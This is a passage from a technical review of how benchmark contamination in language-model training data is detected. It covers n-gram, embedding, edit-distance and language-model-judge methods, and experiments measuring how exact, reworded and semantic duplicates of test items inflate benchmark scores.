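Yang and colleagues compared this method with n-gram matching and with their own "LLM decontaminator". Their tool uses embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item, then uses a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to check whether each text is a rephrased copy. Each comparison used 100 pairs of an item and its reworded or translated version, and 100 random pairs. The table shows the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The MMLU columns give the range over algebra, sociology and US history.

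| Method | MMLU, reworded in English | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, reworded in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

The team checked each reworded item with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tried again if it still matched. The zeros for n-gram matching therefore show that someone can evade an n-gram filter, but not how often accidental paraphrases do.

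Embeddings worked well for finding reworded copies in most cases, but finding translated copies required a multilingual model. That model had an F1 score of 0.11 on reworded US history questions, which is odd because it found nearly all the Chinese versions of the same questions.

An embedding threshold is as hard to choose as an edit-distance threshold, because texts on the same subject resemble each other whether or not they are copies. Yang and colleagues found that a cosine threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, while 0.8 would miss reworded sociology questions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, had the same problem with post-training data for a cybersecurity model. Embedding search matched 28% of the questions in CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity test, to a general collection named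 Tülu 3, but a language-model judge confirmed only three of the 500 (0.6%). They suggest that embedding models are trained on little security text and give high similarity scores to texts that share vocabulary but not content.

In the Olmo data, fewer than 1% of candidate pairs with a cosine similarity under about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. So a high threshold still lets in some false matches and may miss a large share of the duplicates.

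The other obstacle is computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end GPUs to embed roughly 260 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it from the 1% pretraining sample. At that speed, the whole pretraining corpus would take around 200 days on the same GPUs.

Tree edit distance measures how much two sentences differ in syntax by counting the nodes that one has to insert, delete or relabel to turn one parse tree into the other. *SPENCE* (2026) uses a syntactic distance to test models on questions that they have to translate into database queries. It ranks paraphrases of each question by their distance from the original and measures the model's accuracy at each rank. Accuracy fell considerably for the most distant paraphrases, which could mean that the models had memorised the original wording or that distant paraphrases are harder to understand. The method doesn't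 search training data, so it can be useful when a developer has not released any.

### Language-model judges and their misses

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, a translation or a program with renamed identifiers when given both texts. Running it on every possible pair would take too long, so developers use it on candidates that a faster search has selected.

Yang and colleagues report no false positives for their judge, so its F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on the reworded MMLU questions mean that it detected between 89% and 94% of them. However, the random pairs in the test were easy to reject. Separating copies from changed instances, or from other problems that use the same method, would be much harder.

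Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem, whether in nearly the same words or in different ones. But when the benchmark item was a special case of the training problem, as in the example with 0s and 1s, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. The CodeForces figure comes from only 23 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 53%.

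The judge also labeled up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates, a high rate when real copies are rare, so the team had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

They also used the judge's labels to train two smaller models that could screen more text with less compute. On pairs held back from training, these models had a precision of about 97% and found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates. Those figures measure agreement with the judge, so they leave out any mistakes the models share with it. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, so precision would be much lower in a real corpus, where duplicates are rarer.

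Judges can fail on easy cases too. Weerawardhena and colleagues examined a dataset built from the tasks in CTIBench, another cybersecurity benchmark. On one part of the benchmark, exact matching found copies of 83.1% of the items, but the embedding search followed by the judge confirmed only 74.9%, so it missed some exact copies. The judge may have been shown only some of the matches.

### Combining the methods

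Recent pipelines use string matching and embeddings to choose candidates, then leave the decision to a judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a pipeline for post-training data:

1. It computes the share of each benchmark question's 8-grams and 13-grams that occur in a training prompt.
2. It cuts both texts into overlapping chunks of 512 bytes, embeds the chunks, and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two. This way, a copied question stands out even in a long prompt.
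3. For each question, it keeps the 20 prompts with the highest combined score and the top two on each separate measure.
4. It sends a pair to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if the cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or the n-gram overlap is at least 0.5.
5. It removes the training sample if the judge labels it as contaminating and rates the severity at 3 or higher.

The limit on candidates could leave copies in the data. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match, and for 75.9% when they checked the top 100. Many MBPP problems had dozens of duplicates. The Nemotron team processes its data in separate portions, so the limit matters less if it applies to each portion.

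*TRACER* (2026) sends fewer pairs to the language-model judge by using two embedding thresholds for code problems. It accepts every pair above the upper threshold as a duplicate, rejects every pair below the lower one, and uses the judge only for those in between. This is efficient when there are millions of pairs, but the judge never checks a changed instance that scores above the upper threshold or a disguised copy that scores below the lower one.

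Edit distance could supply candidates to either pipeline. In the Nemotron design, it would add short questions with a few scattered changes, which break most of the 8-grams and 13-grams. An embedding search would probably find many of the same pairs, so the gain from adding edit distance depends on how many the embedding search misses. A developer can measure that by running both searches on a sample of the data, then running the judge on the pairs that only edit distance found.

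## How much copies at different distances raise scores

A threshold on edit distance makes sense only if training on a close copy raises a score more than training on a distant one. Training on a copy may improve a model's performance on the copied item alone, or also on other items in the same benchmark or on related benchmarks. In the experiments below, edit distance predicts the gain on the copied item fairly well but the gain on the rest of the benchmark poorly.

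### Memorisation fades gradually

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much of a text a model memorises when it trains on altered copies. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each. For 100 of the passages, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered copies into a collection of public-domain books. They then continued pretraining small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on the books, and tested how reliably the probabilities a model gave to the original passages revealed which ones it had trained on.

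Repeating this with different numbers of exact copies gave them a scale. On that scale, ρ is the number of exact copies that one altered copy is worth. If nine altered copies add as much memorisation as six exact ones, for example, ρ is about 0.67. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Alteration of the 100-token passage | Tokens replaced or added | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
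| Tokens replaced with plausible ones | 10 | 0.65 |
| Tokens replaced with random ones | 10 | 0.54 |
| Tokens replaced with plausible ones | 15 | 0.52 |
| Tokens replaced with random ones | 15 | 0.43 |
| Tokens replaced with random ones | 20 | 0.34 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Tokens replaced with plausible ones | 50 | 0.19 |

The other three models gave similar results for replaced tokens. Across all the replacements, insertions and reorderings, ρ fell as Levenshtein distance rose. It also fell with distance for altered copies that the team found in a real web corpus. This is the best direct support for using edit distance at all.

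ρ never drops suddenly, so the results don't support any particular threshold. The effects of several distant copies can also add up. Three copies with 20 random replacements each have about the same effect as one exact copy, so a filter that removes the exact copy and leaves the other three removes only about half of the total effect.

A copy's effect also depends on the kind of edit. The copy with 40 inserted tokens is twice as far from the original as the copy with 20 replaced tokens, but it has twice the effect. The longer-text score ranks them in the wrong order, giving 0.71 to the copy with insertions and 0.80 to the one with replacements, so a threshold of 0.75 would miss the more harmful copy. The sum score at least ranks them correctly, at 0.83 and 0.80. Thresholds can also miss reordered copies. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled blocks of ten tokens until half of all token pairs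 had changed order, ρ was still 0.44, although such a copy has a longer-text score of about 0.7 at most.

Paraphrases written by language models had less effect, with ρ between 0.13 and 0.34. ρ was highest for the paraphrases that kept the most of the original tokens. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning, led to more memorisation than any of the paraphrases. Memorisation in these models therefore depended mainly on shared tokens, which is the assumption behind using string distance, though larger models trained from scratch may differ.

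But these passages were not questions, so there were no answers to score. A model can recognize the wording of a test question and still answer it wrong, so separate experiments are needed to measure the effect on scores.

### Fine-tuning on reworded test sets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered copies of whole test sets and tested them on the originals. For MMLU, they altered both the questions and the answer options. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

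| Model and benchmark | Before | Exact copies | Reworded copies | Translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 100 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6 | 100 | 86.7 | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 | not tested |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 100 | 67.7 | 45.7 (C) |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |

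Copies at greater edit distances produce smaller gains, but even the translated copies raise every score. In one case, the more distant copies raised the score more. When the team changed only the MMLU questions and kept the options the same, the 7B model scored 88.5 after training on reworded English questions and 91.1 after training on Chinese ones, which are much further from the originals. Perhaps the model could recognise the items from the unchanged options alone, in which case the distance between the questions hardly mattered.

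These gains are close to a worst case. For MMLU, the models were trained on the altered test set for 16 epochs. The MMLU and GSM8K comparisons are also slightly uneven, because the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones had none.

Even exact copies raise scores less when a model trains on fewer of them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On one of the benchmarks, AMC 2023, the copies made no difference. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples helped more than adding the copies, giving an average of 61.2%.

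### Gains on items that nobody copied

Neither experiment shows whether the models had learned only the copied items. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on copies of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field.

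They made semantic duplicates of items from three benchmarks. MuSR consists of long murder mysteries, each generated from a tree of facts, and its duplicates were new stories written from the same tree or an altered version of it. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the task and wrote a different Python solution. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the model before fine-tuning.

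| Training data | Copied half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic (three versions) | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

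Subtracting the gain on the other half from the gain on the copied half gives the part that depends on having seen that particular item. For exact copies, this is about 14 points on MBPP, 5 on ZebraLogic and less than 1 on MuSR. For semantic duplicates, it is 1.5 points on MBPP and roughly zero on MuSR. Each half has only 125 to 500 items, so differences of a few points could be chance. On MuSR, then, a copy of the test item raised the score no more than another item from the same benchmark did, and removing every copy of the tested items would have prevented none of the gain.

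The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because the leak into Olmo 3's training data probably included many of the "other" puzzles.

Part of the gain may come from the worked solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR items. When the team used solutions by a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, in a three-epoch version of the experiment, training on exact copies brought Olmo 3 to 82.5% instead of 87.1%. Olmo 3 was apparently learning how to reason through this type of mystery as well as learning the answers.

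To check whether similar subject matter was enough, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the benchmark items. Accuracy rose 2.4 points on MBPP and fell 14 on ZebraLogic. On MuSR it rose 2.6 or fell 0.7, depending on the source of the texts. They conclude that duplication causes the gains, not similarity of topic. For MuSR the check is weak, because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR problem. It rules out loosely related text as the cause, but not fresh problems of the same type. The gain on the other half suggests that fresh problems would help a great deal.

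### A realistic number of copies

The same team then tried to match the amount of contamination in real post-training data. In their search for MBPP duplicates, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were real duplicates, or about 4 per item in every 10,000 texts. They took 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. They then fine-tuned three base models on this set for ten epochs. The table shows how many points higher each model's final accuracy was than that of the same model fine-tuned only on clean data.

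| Model | Exact, copied half | Exact, other half | Semantic, copied half | Semantic, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +23.0 | +0.2 | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +38.8 | +6.6 | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +37.7 | +11.7 | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Here, closer copies raised scores more on the copied items. The Qwen models got 99% and 100% of those items right after training on exact copies, and 74% and 78% after training on semantic duplicates. The part of the gain tied to the copied item was 23 to 32 points for exact copies and 3 to 6 for semantic duplicates. On the half of the benchmark that was not copied, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact copies or more. An edit-distance filter would remove the exact copies and their large effect on individual items, but leave a gain of about 10 points across the benchmark.

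The number of duplicates is realistic for each item but not for the benchmark as a whole. Because all 125 items had duplicates at once, MuSR problems made up 5% of the training data, whereas the team had found none in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The duplication rate also comes from MBPP, whose beginners' exercises recur far more often than harder problems do. Part of Olmo 3's gain on the other half arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

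Gains that spread in this way are hard to detect afterwards. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) estimates contamination in 47 public models by comparing their accuracy on original and paraphrased items. This comparison measures the advantage from the original wording. A model that has learned from semantic duplicates should do better on both versions, so the comparison would miss much of its gain.

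### Copies scattered through pretraining data

Fine-tuning concentrates the copies in a small dataset, so Singh and colleagues consider it a less clear guide to contamination spread through a pretraining corpus. *Hubble* tested that case directly by planting test items in pretraining data between 1 and 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on items that were not planted mostly stayed the same, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests, so the gains largely did not spread to other items as Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR.

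Models whose pretraining data included MMLU questions only in reworded form could not answer the originals, whereas Yang and colleagues' models scored above 80% after fine-tuning on such questions. The likely reason is that the pretraining data contained only a few paraphrases among 100 billion tokens, while the fine-tuning made 16 passes over a reworded test set. Rewording did help with simple facts. When the *Hubble* team planted invented biographies many times, their 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone better after training on varied paraphrases than after training on exact copies.

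Edit distance also doesn't measure when a copy appeared in training or how much other text the corpus contained. In *Hubble*, models forgot items planted only in the first quarter of training and best memorised those planted in the last quarter. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports deliberately adding test items to the final stage of pretraining. Even then, the gains were smaller than expected, and the model did not reach perfect accuracy.

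Paraphrased copies can still distort a score at that stage. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased items from the science benchmark GPQA accidentally entered the model's training data. The developers had meant to paraphrase only the training portions of benchmarks, but GPQA's entire test set is labeled "train". The model's GPQA score rose slowly across checkpoints, and the developers could not distinguish this rise from genuine improvement.

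### Are changed instances practice or contamination?

Xin considers changed instances, such as variant (b) of the train item, legitimate practice. Memorising the answer to (b) would not help with the original question, so any benefit must come from learning the method, which is what training is for.

Yang and colleagues argue the opposite. They think a model trained on problems that differ from the test only in their numbers tends to memorise the solution, so its score overstates its ability in maths. The results of Spiesberger and colleagues give this some support. Their models improved on MuSR items they had never seen but not on the control benchmark, a pattern the researchers call shallow generalisation.

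However, the evidence that the gains stay within the benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so that control may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the most closely related of the three to its benchmark, and semantic duplicates raised accuracy on it by 11.7 points.

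*Hubble* has a more direct test of near-copies with different answers, though in language rather than arithmetic. WinoGrande consists of sentences in which the model has to work out what a word refers to, and many come in pairs that differ only slightly. In a well-known example of the type, "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. When the team planted one sentence of a pair in the pretraining data, models did worse on the other than on sentences with no planted twin. So a text one word away from a test item can lower the score on that item, and a filter that removes the text would raise the score.

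The ZebraLogic puzzles with new categories are another partial test, since they keep the original logic but their answers are worded differently. Training on puzzles with new categories and shuffled clues changed accuracy by less than a point on either half. Neither result can be assumed to hold for maths problems, where a model can reuse the whole calculation with new numbers.

If a text counts as contamination because it helps with other items of the same benchmark, the official training portion of GSM8K should count too, since it was written to resemble the test. Yet developers generally treat training on it as legitimate, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses models fine-tuned on such training portions as its uncontaminated comparison. Justifying the removal of changed instances but not the training portion would require evidence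 that a changed instance gives an extra advantage on the item it resembles.

A suitable experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on number-changed versions of half the test items, and another on the same number of problems that need the same methods but use different templates. The experimenter would then test both on the original items. If the first model did better only on the items whose templates were in its training data, number-changed versions would be a form of contamination, and the low distance an edit-distance filter assigns them would be appropriate. If the two models did equally well, Xin would be right to keep them. Testing both models on versions with new numbers would show whether any advantage came from training on the template or from memorization of something about the original.
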